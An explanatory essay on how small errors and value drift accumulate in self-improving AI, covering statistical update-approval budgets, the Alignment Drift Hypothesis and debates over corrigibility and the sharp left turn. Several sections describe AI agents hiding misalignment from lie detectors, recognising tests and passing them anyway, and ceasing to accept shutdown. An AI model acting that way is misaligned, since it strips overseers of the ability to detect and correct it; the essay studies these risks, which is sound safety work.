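Errors in the same direction grow in proportion to the number of steps, and random errors grow with the square root of that number. Partly corrected errors level off when each correction removes as much as the next step adds. For example, if each step adds $1 to a $500 limit and each correction removes a fifth of the accumulated error, the limit settles at $505, because a fifth of the $5 error is $1.

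The correction works only if the reference point is the original $500. Likewise, *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, measures drift from the initial model, not the previous one.

A one-sided check can make random errors add up in one direction. Suppose users complain when the assistant asks too often, so developers reject half of the versions that lower the limit and none of those that raise it. Each step now raises the limit by 25 cents on average, so after 100 steps it is about $525.

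The arithmetic does not determine which pattern a real system follows. A system that helped its developers find and repair its errors would follow the third pattern, provided the repairs kept up as the system changed.

### Dividing a fixed error budget

Regulators of medical software face this problem in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration traditionally approved only fixed algorithms, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update approved algorithms under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such protocols. Two simple protocols used the same error level for every test. One compared each update with the first approved version, and the other compared it with the current version.

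Under protocols without a limit on the overall error rate, accuracy often declined gradually, a problem that drug researchers call bio-creep. One cause is that errors add up over repeated tests. If a test wrongly approves 5 percent of worthless updates, a manufacturer that submits 100 of them has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Another cause is that these tests usually tolerate a small loss of accuracy, and such losses can accumulate. Protocols that limited errors across the whole series controlled the decline without rejecting many more good updates.

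To limit errors across an unlimited series, developers can fix a total budget δ and give test number k an allowance of

δ / [k(k + 1)].

With a budget δ of 5 percent, the first test is allowed a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. The allowances for the first n tests add up to δ × n/(n + 1), which is always less than δ, so the probability of ever accepting a bad change stays below 5 percent however many changes the developers test.

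Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, built this idea into a Statistical Gödel Machine, which keeps the Gödel machine's rule of adopting only justified changes but accepts statistical evidence in place of proof. A candidate that passes a quick screening goes through a series of direct comparisons with the current version. In their simulations, the test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 each time the candidate wins and by 0.8 each time it loses. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The first test is allowed a 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of wrongly accepting such a candidate, so it accepts a candidate if the stake reaches 40.

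Later tests have smaller allowances and need a larger stake, but the amount of evidence they require rises slowly. A candidate that won every comparison would pass the first test after 21 wins, the 40th after 58 and the billionth after 244.

Real candidates win only some of the time, and Wu and colleagues limited each test to 512 comparisons. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each and compared the shared budget with a fixed 5 percent level for every test:

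| Best candidates win | Rule | Runs that accepted a change with no benefit | Useful changes accepted per run | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% of comparisons | Fixed level | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| 62.5% of comparisons | Shared budget | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 55% of comparisons | Fixed level | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 55% of comparisons | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

When the best candidates were clearly better, the shared budget barely reduced progress, although it used about 20 percent more comparisons. When they were only slightly better, it eliminated three quarters of the improvement. This matters for the small-step proposal because small changes tend to bring small gains. None of the runs with a shared budget accepted a change that made the system worse, but by the 3/p rule, 2,000 runs without such an error show only that the rate is below about 0.15 percent.

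Progress may also stop. A candidate that wins 55 percent of its comparisons has a 24 percent chance of passing the first full test, 5 percent at the tenth and 1 percent at the 40th. No test with the same allowance and the same 512 comparisons could raise the chance at the 40th above 4 percent. Wu and colleagues proved that if every test has the same limit on win-or-lose comparisons, a system that divides its budget in this way will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. To keep accepting changes, it has to collect more evidence for later tests.

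The first experiments with the method also show how demanding it is. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that it had certified a change to an image classifier that raised accuracy from 85.5 to 87.9 percent over 25 pairs of training runs. In a September 2026 revision, they no longer count that change as certified, because the statistical lower limit on the gain was below zero. The gain may well be real, but the test has to allow for much larger differences between runs than any that occurred. The method also rejected a change on a larger image task that seemed to add 2.9 percentage points in a short screening but lost 4 points in a longer test.

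Tests that need less computation would make strict budgets more practical. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tests all candidates on the same tasks in a random order, reuses earlier scores, and stops as soon as the answer is clear. In six series of rounds in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed an average of 19.4 percent of the possible scores and made no wrong decisions.

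### What an error budget leaves out

An error budget limits the chance of wrongly concluding that a change improves the average score, but it does not rule out rare disasters. A successor that plans better but deletes a user's backups once in 10,000 tasks could easily pass, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. The billionth test above needs only about 12 times as much evidence as the first because it checks only the average score. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 billion would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

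The guarantee also depends on the tasks staying the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of tests assume the data come from one unchanging source. An assistant that learns to make payments will get different tasks from one that only managed files.

Even when the tasks stay the same, a better average score can hide large changes in behaviour. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the language model inside them stays fixed. Its rule accepts a change only if the gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh any possible losses on tasks it used to pass. If the combined errors of all the tests stay within a single budget, the last version scores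 better than the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

Cai and colleagues also derived a much weaker limit on how much performance on individual tasks can change in total, counting both gains and losses. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 out of 1 and fails 20 percent of its tasks. Each accepted change adds at least 0.02 to the score through previously failed tasks and alters performance on the others by at most 0.02 on average. Even with no measurement error, the limit exceeds 1 after four changes, and since 1 is the largest change possible, it then rules nothing out. The average score is still guaranteed to rise, but the agent might become good at very different tasks.

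The same rule stops working as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are too small to outweigh the losses the rule must allow for. With a 20 percent failure rate, an allowed change of 0.05 on previously successful tasks and a combined measurement error of 0.03, the ceiling is 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.03, or 0.93. Cai and colleagues showed that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can go further, though confirming smaller gains can take more and more testing.

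In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) used an error budget in a working coding agent that could change only a small add-on and the software around a fixed model. With one strong model, the full system solved four more of 52 programming tasks than a control version did, and with another it solved five more. The choice of underlying model made a larger difference. Sengupta noted that such checks can only select among behaviours the fixed model already produces, so this safety method also limits what the steps can achieve.

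### Agents that approve their own changes

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what can happen when nobody else checks an agent's changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues had shown that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues asked whether this is still true for an agent that is only nearly rational.

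In their model, the agent chooses two things at each moment: an action, and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will use next. It can earn between 0 and 1 per moment, and a reward one moment later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. The most it can earn in total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. Changing its policy neither costs nor earns anything directly, and no one can correct it. Tětek and colleagues considered four imperfections:

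- The agent makes choices worth up to ε less than the best available.
- Its goal differs from the correct one by up to ε at each moment.
- Its probabilities for what will happen next are off by up to ε.
- It cares less about the future than it should.

Only the first can cause a loss that grows over time. After t moments, the agent may have lost future value of up to

ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

until it has lost everything there was to gain. The reason is discounting. At the start, a loss of 1 that begins 230 moments later counts as only about 0.1 when γ is 0.99. An agent whose choices may fall short by 0.1 can therefore switch to a policy that will do that much damage later. By about moment 690, the possible loss reaches the maximum of 100. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate faster. With γ at 0.9 and the same ε, it could lose everything by about moment 45.

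An agent with one of the other imperfections chooses perfectly according to slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discounting. It never adopts a policy that looks worse to it, so self-modification does not increase the possible loss, but that loss can be large from the beginning. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the loss from a wrong goal is at most 2 out of 100. The upper bound for wrong beliefs is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

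These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stressed that an actual agent may do better. The loss can also grow this way only if the agent is judged solely from its starting point. If every later version had to make choices within ε of the best available in its own situation, as measured by the original goal, its loss at that moment could not exceed ε. A check at each step could therefore prevent the exponential decline if it used the original goal and measured long-term value accurately. A nearly rational agent cannot be relied on to run this check itself, because the same errors would affect its judgement of the check.

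### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

A check can also become less reliable because developers keep using it. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examined what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that if developers keep using the same unreliable measures to select for alignment, an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications.

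The story begins with an AI agent whose long-term memory gradually changes its values. At first the changes are obvious and developers train them away. Later the agent hides them, and developers use lie detectors. Agents that the detectors catch become aligned again, but may drift again. Misaligned agents that escape detection stay misaligned, so undetected misalignment becomes more common with every round.

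One argument for the hypothesis compares alignment to a warm pot in a cold room, since both are unusual states that random changes tend to destroy. Clymer and colleagues themselves objected that hidden misalignment is also an unusual state, which leaves unexplained why random changes would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment and not the other way. For that to happen, there would have to be many more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. Training would also need a path between the two along which performance never drops much, and a long series of changes would have to favour the more numerous kind of model. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

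**A simulated population.** To see how fast drift might happen, they simulated 10,000 agents. All start aligned. Each has its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and each is either detectable or undetectable. At every step:

1. Some aligned agents become misaligned, according to their probabilities.
2. Developers remove every misaligned agent that is detectable.
3. New aligned agents replace them, with properties drawn from those present in the current population.

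Alignment declined surprisingly slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly tend to get caught early, so the remaining population drifts ever more slowly. After 10 steps, most remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps they take more than 20. About as many agents therefore drift between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 10 and 20. If another 2 percent of the population drifted with each doubling, 20 percent would drift between steps 10 and 10,240.

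The result depends heavily on the starting population. The slow decline occurred when many agents had almost no tendency to drift. With fewer such agents, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed. The simulation also assumes that developers can discard the worst agents from a large population. A single series from V0 to Vn benefits from such selection only if developers test several candidates at each step and can tell which are stable.

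**Training against a detector.** Their second model represents gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the score. It has only four parameters: capability, alignment, the detector's bias and the detector's noise. Without noise, the detector reports

alignment + bias, up to a maximum of 1.

Training rewards capability and a high detector reading. It also occasionally lowers alignment slightly, as an unrepresentative batch of training data might.

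In this formula, raising the bias increases the reading as much as raising alignment does, so gradient descent splits each correction equally between them. Suppose alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0, and small pushes lower alignment to 0.9. The reading falls to 0.9, and training restores it to 1 by adding 0.05 to each. Alignment is now 0.95, and the detector overstates it by 0.05. Each further round lowers alignment by a net 0.05. After 20 rounds, alignment is 0 and the detector still reads 1.

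Noise is a second problem because a noisy detector sometimes reports misalignment in a perfectly aligned model, and training then raises the detector's bias. Clymer and colleagues found that noise alone made the detector more biased even after they removed the pushes toward misalignment, and that alignment still fell when they removed the noise instead.

Alignment no longer fell to zero when Clymer and colleagues added a penalty on the detector's bias. The penalty represents the capability a model would lose by fooling the detector. For example, a lie detector might rely on parts of the network that the model also uses to reason about its situation, so distorting those parts would make the model worse at other tasks, such as writing code. With a high enough penalty, the model stayed aligned. The best detectors for repeated use may therefore be those that a model cannot evade without becoming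 less capable.

Developers can also avoid the equal split by using a detector only to accept or reject finished candidates, never as a training signal. Gradient descent would then not optimize for passing the detector. But candidates that happen to evade it would still survive, as they do in the population simulation.

**A test on real models.** Clymer and colleagues also tested one part of the hypothesis, that models become misaligned when nobody selects for alignment. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3 70B on ordinary instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged aligned behaviour. They then gave it scenarios in which it could break the law or mislead people to protect itself. In one, an AI could give lawmakers honest technical advice about a proposed off-switch for AI systems, or exaggerate the difficulties to scare them away from it.

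Llama hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini became more misaligned at first and then less so, which does not fit steady drift. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference and called the results inconclusive. The test used only one kind of training data. It also did not include a detector, so it did not measure whether repeated correction weakens one.

They concluded that the hypothesis is probably either false or not a problem in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without any effort to make it honest or harmless, should have been a clear case of drift, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Secretly misaligned models may not outnumber aligned ones, and fooling a detector may always reduce performance somewhat. Even if drift is real, removing the agents that drift fastest may keep drift slow. But they thought the hypothesis might describe more capable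 systems better, since such systems could hide misalignment more skilfully and would have more training and longer memories.

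## Arguments about whether small errors correct themselves

Developers can keep small errors from adding up by correcting the ones they notice. Some alignment researchers hope that the AI will help, because an AI that is nearly right about what people want should try to correct its remaining mistakes.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano compared two kinds of agent. The first wants its successors to share its own preferences. If it has inherited a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and its successors may add more. The second, a corrigible agent, wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even though it knows them only roughly.

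Take the assistant that should ask before it spends more than $500, and suppose that training leaves it with a limit of $550. If it values that limit for its own sake, it will build a successor with the same limit. If it is corrigible, it treats $550 as an estimate, and the argument runs like this:

1. Even a rough idea of what the overseer wants includes the fact that the overseer would prefer the AI to have a more accurate one.
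2. When the assistant helps to build a successor, it therefore asks about the limit or points out that it is unsure.
3. The successor starts with a better estimate, perhaps $510, and has the same reason to improve it.
4. An assistant that started at $450 would do the same, so both end up near $500.

A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same place, just as a marble released anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom. If corrigibility has a wide basin, V0 only has to be close enough to corrigible, and further steps should reduce its errors. Christiano compared this series of steps to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

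He thought this kind of corrigibility would be fairly easy to learn. An AI needs to know very little about people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button, and a smarter AI should predict this better. By contrast, he thought that if an AI accepted correction only because it shared its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could turn it into an adversary.

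Christiano also acknowledged two weaknesses. Some changes that look small would still push an AI out of the basin, so developers need a design that makes such changes unlikely. If an AI learns corrigibility through training, it may not stay corrigible in unfamiliar situations, so developers can't rely on corrigibility alone to prevent such failures.

The argument that small errors correct themselves works best when an AI has mistaken beliefs about what people want. If an assistant instead knows the limit should be $500 but prefers $550, it has no reason to ask.

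### Errors in the overseer's own values

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). Overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may, for example, give too much weight to a current ideology or choose advisers who always agree with them. An AI that defers to them will help them act on these mistakes. People and AI together would end up with the right values only if there were a basin around human values as well. But then an AI that tried to learn human values and act on them directly could also recover from a poor start, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

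One reader guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. Good principles of reasoning can expose a mistaken belief about a particular value. An unwillingness to hear objections, one of Dai's examples, would prevent that. Another reader thought corrigibility at least makes people less likely to get stuck with the wrong values. Dai doubted this, because people who are bad at revising their values could use a corrigible AI to make their mistakes permanent.

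A third reader pointed out that people and AI would influence each other. Each step might seem reasonable to people at the time, yet the series could end somewhere that people today would reject. Comparing each version of an assistant only with the previous one carries a similar risk, but here the overseers' standards drift too, so a series could preserve corrigibility perfectly and still end badly.

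### A million directions of change

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubted that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. He argued that an AI that learns and reflects can change in an enormous number of directions, and something would have to pull it back from every change that makes it less corrigible. Even if each direction had only a one-in-a-million chance of lacking this pull, an AI with a million independent directions would have a 63 percent chance of lacking it in at least one.

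Nobody can measure corrigibility perfectly, because a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can behave identically for different reasons. If developers had such a measure, they could train the AI on the result, and training would oppose every departure from corrigibility, however many directions it could drift in. Without one, the AI would have to monitor itself, and a change could damage the monitoring or the AI's idea of what corrigibility means.

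Byrnes gave the example of a corrigible AI that studies psychology and realises how much its supervisor cares about her best friend. Because the AI tends to adopt her attitudes, it comes to care about the friend too. It then imagines that the supervisor might one day try to hurt the friend, and decides it would disobey if she did. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer fully corrigible, even though it never held a false belief or tried to change its goals.

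One reader replied that the same reasoning would prove that valleys do not exist. At the lowest point of a valley, the ground must rise in infinitely many directions, but those directions are not independent, because the same geological processes shaped them all. Likewise, most possible changes to an AI would make it worse, so the changes that training or the AI would make probably lie in relatively few directions. Byrnes answered that this still leaves a great many directions, since every insight an AI might have is a different change.

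Another reader argued that a single reason could cover every direction. An AI that understands a change and wants to stay corrigible will reject the change if it makes the AI less corrigible, just as most people would refuse a pill that made them more willing to murder. Byrnes replied that nobody knows what a thought will do to them until they have had it, and afterwards they may not want to go back. As one remedy, Byrnes suggested keeping an early version of the AI and waking it from time to time so it can undo changes it considers harmful.

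The discussion also separated the claim that a fully corrigible AI will stay that way from the claim that a partly corrigible AI will help people make it fully corrigible. Byrnes argued against the second claim by describing an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon. It would seem more than 99.9 percent corrigible because the exception hardly ever applies, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. An AI can therefore behave almost like a fully corrigible one and still be outside the basin of attraction.

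Whether small errors correct themselves depends on how the changes come about, so counting directions cannot settle the dispute. A developer who chooses which changes to adopt can reject many of them. But the AI in the example changed through ordinary learning, without any step that a developer could have checked, so checking new versions would not be enough for an AI that keeps learning after release.

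### What Harms withdrew

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, built a research agenda around the basin in 2024. Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. In 2025, after discussions with Jeremy Gillen and others, Harms withdrew parts of the argument.

The agenda included a formula for the power of the person the AI serves, which the AI was supposed to maximise. It imagines that the person's action expresses certain values, judges the outcome by those values, and subtracts a baseline:

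power = average value when the action expresses the values used to judge the outcome − average value when the action expresses other, randomly drawn values

Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and a kitchen fire −100. An AI that always serves what the person asks for scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A second AI can tell which drink the person really wants, and starts a fire whenever the request matches it. In the first term, the imagined request matches the real wish only half the time, so the average is −49.5. In the second term, the request always matches, so the average is −100. The second AI therefore scores −49.5 + 100 = 50.5, far more than the obedient AI. Because people usually ask for what they want, it would nearly always start a fire.

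None of the researchers who had read the work seem to have noticed the flaw in the formula. Removing the second term would fix this example, but when a request is ambiguous, the AI might gather power for whatever values are most common. Harms recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. If the formula had been used as a fixed reference point, every version of the AI would have inherited its flaw.

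Harms also came to think that the basin metaphor makes the plan look easier than it is. In the metaphor, minds are arranged by how corrigible they are, so a nearly corrigible mind is right beside a fully corrigible one. But developers change weights and code, and small changes to these can greatly affect corrigibility. A nearly corrigible network might also need a different architecture to become fully corrigible.

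One reader added that training might push an AI away from corrigibility. If slightly flattering answers earn slightly more reward than corrigible ones, each round of training makes the AI more flattering. The errors are then all in the same direction, so the AI's preference for being corrigible has to be strong enough to overcome them.

Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values in general. But Harms called the research "very nascent" in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) and wrote that even specialists seemed confused about the basics. Harms also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially nobody had tested the idea of corrigibility as an AI's only goal, whether in training runs or in any other way.

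### Gillen on why testing stops helping

The basin argument relies on people finding and fixing whatever flaws remain. Gillen argued in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that this process quickly removes the visible flaws and then stalls before reaching the most important ones.

Gillen gives the example of a company that builds a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. The ship has to survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear. The engineers soon find and fix the leaks and drag that show up on the lake. The ship then passes every test, but nobody knows how it will hold up against salt, rust and large waves. The engineers can still succeed if they estimate how much stress a storm will cause and test each part separately. To do that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable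 theory.

When developers test a new AI, it has little control over anything, has learned little since training and has not thought about how to improve itself. After it has helped with ten large research projects, it may have redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, learned to avoid its usual mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen used human psychology to illustrate how such changes can reveal goals that were hidden before:

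- People may not know that they want something until it comes within reach.
- A habit can keep someone's behaviour acceptable until they examine it and decide to drop it.
- Someone may seek the approval of an imagined mentor, who becomes easy to fool as the person grows cleverer.
- Strange ideas, such as thoughts about infinity, can change how people understand what they care about.

Imagining a mentor's reaction to its plans might also deter an AI from manipulating its real overseer. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes described a person who admires someone honest and takes pride in being honest too. This person would hesitate to win the admired person's praise by deception, because they would imagine that person disapproving as soon as they thought of the plan. Byrnes had no design for an AI that judged its plans this way, and a reader asked what would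 correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is good.

Gillen expects failure even if developers go through the changes slowly and keep testing and retraining along the way, much as the small-step proposal recommends. First, an AI that is better at research than people could discover that it would rather not be corrigible, recognise the tests and pass them anyway. Second, when developers train away a bad behaviour, they may leave its cause in place and lose their evidence of it. Reading the AI's written reasoning would help only partly, because a hidden goal might not appear there before conditions change.

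Gillen accepted that each flaw developers fix improves the odds, but thought the benefit soon levels off and this route to advanced AI is "near guaranteed to fail". In the best outcome Gillen could foresee, developers notice that they can no longer find and fix problems, then pause and work on systems whose beliefs and desires they can read.

One reader asked Gillen why an AI could not notice an emerging problem and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen replied that people who notice a bad habit usually stop endorsing it at once. Others answered that people often keep habits they no longer endorse, and that religious people often lose their faith in stages. Gillen agreed that some changes could be gradual enough to report. For example, an AI might notice that it was starting to know more than its overseer.

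Another reader pointed out that engineers can imitate ten years of rust in about a month by soaking bolts in warm seawater. Similarly, developers could let an isolated copy of an AI work through ten research projects before relying on the original. But soaking the bolts helps only because engineers already know rust is a danger. Also, unlike a bolt, an AI might behave differently if it recognised the test.

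The same reader argued that an AI that is unsure what people want will keep learning, and will do more of the correcting itself as it becomes more capable. Gillen replied that such an AI would stop deferring to people once it thought it understood them well enough. Gillen also thought that the dangerous flaws are ones an AI would not want to fix.

Gillen's confidence comes largely from imagining possible designs and counting the flaws that would pass every test. As Gillen acknowledged, this can overstate the risk by including very implausible flaws. The seawater example also shows that engineers can sometimes reproduce ocean conditions in lake tests. But Gillen is right that fixing visible flaws is weak evidence about hidden ones. Going slowly helps only if flaws become visible before they become dangerous, and none of these arguments can establish whether they do.

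### Exact copies and changing interpretations

When a goal is written down, it is easy to prevent drift caused by storage errors. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman asked whether institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and concluded that computers could store the goal almost perfectly for that long. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 3 in a million, and a vote among five reduces it to about 1 in 100 million.

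This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places. Redundancy can also protect calculations, with manageable overhead.

However, correcting errors does not stop an AI from changing as a result of correct calculations. Suppose the stored goal is "every citizen has one vote". If people later learn to copy minds onto computers, the AI has to decide whether each copy is a citizen. The goal's text has not changed, but the AI's answer may depend on what it has learned since. If its goals and knowledge are mixed together, as they are in human minds, learning could also change its goals.

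Finnveden and colleagues proposed several safeguards:

- The institution could restart an AI from its original state to judge difficult cases.
- Less experienced versions could supervise versions that had learned more.
- Several copies could hear the same arguments in different orders and compare their conclusions.
- Many AIs with slightly different backgrounds could vote.

A vote among copies of an AI removes random differences, but it doesn't help if every copy shifts in the same direction. Restarting an AI undoes drift, but it also erases what the AI has learned. A less experienced supervisor may mistake the AI's better understanding for drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that drift is likely if the later version contradicts a clearly stated value, or if its conclusion depends on the order in which it heard the arguments. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid troublesome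 ideas, or even halt philosophical and technological progress.

They thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. But they had in mind AI of roughly human ability that starts with the right goals, in an institution too powerful to have serious rivals. Such an institution can learn slowly or stop learning without being overtaken. The small-step proposal cannot rely on stopping learning, because its purpose is to make the AI more capable.

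### Which motives survive

Drift may favor motives that are useful in almost any environment. In *Value drift threat models*, Garrett Baker imagined an AI with a thousand motives, one of which happens to be exactly the right kind of care for humans. The AI builds a successor with somewhat different motives, and the successor does the same. Baker expects the motives to seek power, build tools and increase intelligence to survive, since they help with almost any task. He thinks care for humans probably disappears, because each version understands it a little differently and, once the AI is powerful enough, nothing outside it reliably corrects these changes.

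If each motive has a 5 percent chance of disappearing at every step and nothing restores it, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting through 20 steps. If a push from the environment has a 50 percent chance of restoring a lost motive at each step, the motive is present about 91 percent of the time in the long run.

Baker described other ways an AI might lose its values. It might use only some of its motives when it designs a successor, much as people who write moral philosophy can forget how much they care about fun. A few strong motives might crowd out many weak ones. The AI might also notice the drift but mistake it for moral progress, or be unable to stop it, like an addict who tries to quit and can't.

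Unlike in Baker's story, developers who use small, checked steps can reject a successor that cares less about people. This would provide the outside push that Baker thinks would be missing, but only while developers can detect the loss and control which version replaces the last. One reader suggested that, as an AI learns and designs successors, at most its most central goal is likely to remain stable. If so, that goal would have to be either care for humans or, as Harms proposed, corrigibility.

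## Arguments about whether a redesign can be divided into small steps

Developers can reject a bad successor only if they can check the change that produced it. The largest gains may require redesigning the architecture or training method, after which the old tests may no longer apply.

People who call a redesign indivisible may mean either that no series of small improvements leads to it, or that such a series exists but nobody can verify its steps. People discussing self-improving AI often confuse these two claims, although the problems they describe need different remedies.

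### Missing paths and unverifiable steps

Suppose developers are considering a new kind of memory for an assistant and a new training method that makes use of it. They score each combination on the same test:

| Memory | Training method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50 |
| New | Old | 40 |
| Old | New | 40 |
| New | New | 80 |

If they accept only improvements, they will stay at 50, because either change alone lowers the score. But if they tolerate a temporary loss, they can build a version that scores 40, keep it out of use, and then make the other change. They can also test both changes together.

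The search gets harder as the number of possible changes grows. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all, so developers need some idea of which changes belong together.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found similar interactions in real networks. Researchers copied blocks of weights from models trained to refuse harmful requests into matching models without that training. Adding another block sometimes made a model refuse less often, and a well-chosen set of blocks could work better than the complete set.

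Tolerating losses does not help with verification. Suppose the old memory is a text file, and developers check the assistant's plans by reading it. The new memory is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. The assistant's test score can go from 50 to 40 to 80, and the developers still won't know whether it will ask before deleting a file in a situation the test left out. They need a new check, and a reason to believe that it measures what the old one measured.

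### An AI that redesigns how it thinks

Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI redesigning itself would differ from earlier kinds of progress. People have improved their tools and scientific methods, but the brains they invent with have changed little in ten thousand years. An AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with and use the improved ones for the next rewrite. It might also rewrite the algorithms it uses to judge whether a rewrite is safe.

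In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that human brains pulled far ahead of chimpanzee brains because one improvement led to another. For example, getting better at modelling others may have helped human ancestors model themselves.

The example is weak support for the claim that no path of small steps exists, since natural selection works mostly through small changes. It better illustrates the problem of verification. Anyone who compared each generation with its parents would have found almost no difference and had little reason to expect Moon landings.

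### The sharp left turn

Human evolution is also the main analogy behind the "sharp left turn". Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), used this term for the point at which an AI's abilities start to work well far outside its training but its alignment does not. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced appetites for food and sex that served this end. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than making reproduction their overriding goal.

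Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about accurate thinking, so training keeps pulling it towards general competence, but nothing pulls its goals towards the intended ones with similar force. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct, while a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in training leaves no error to correct.

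Soares imagined a company that trains an AI to let certain characters in video games remove it from play. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Later the AI becomes much better at reasoning about the world. It keeps its skills but is no longer willing to let people switch it off, because staying in operation helps with nearly any goal.

For the small-step proposal, the danger is that ten steps pass every check and the eleventh, which looks no larger, triggers the sharp left turn Soares describes. The results of the first ten would then be weak evidence about what comes next. Soares was not writing mainly about self-modification, and a sharp left turn could happen without any change to the architecture.

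*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale version of the gap. When language models learned to work with an altered form of text, most of their competence carried over but little of their safety training did.

Other researchers, including Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, think alignment should generalise further than capability. Byrnes reviewed their case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). They argue that people can usually say what they want more easily than they can achieve it. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still object to making one. An AI that learns such preferences can follow them in situations beyond its present abilities, and it can ask when it is unsure.

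Byrnes traced the disagreement to how much an AI learns without people. If people take part in each discovery, they can say what they want in light of it. But an AI working alone might come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them. It would then keep creating situations its training never covered, perhaps faster than anyone could respond. Byrnes expected the shift to this kind of learning to take longer than one training run, possibly a couple of years, which would give developers time for checks if they chose to use it.

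### Goals stated in outdated concepts

A redesign can also leave a goal without a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of the world, the new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. The agent then has to translate its goal into the new model's terms before it can pursue it.

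De Blanc tested a way of doing this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program looked for the translation that made the two models predict each other's behaviour as closely as possible:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
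| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new model still has a right end, so this goal survives. But suppose the goal had been to stand in the third square. The translation gives the new third square a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth square a value of 1, so the agent would move to the fourth. That is correct if the programmer meant "one square from the right end" but wrong if the programmer meant "two squares from the left end", and in the old model both descriptions fit the third square.

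De Blanc wanted goals to translate almost perfectly between nearly identical models, which favours small steps. However, the method was practical only for very small models, and small errors in translation can still add up over a series of steps and change the goals.

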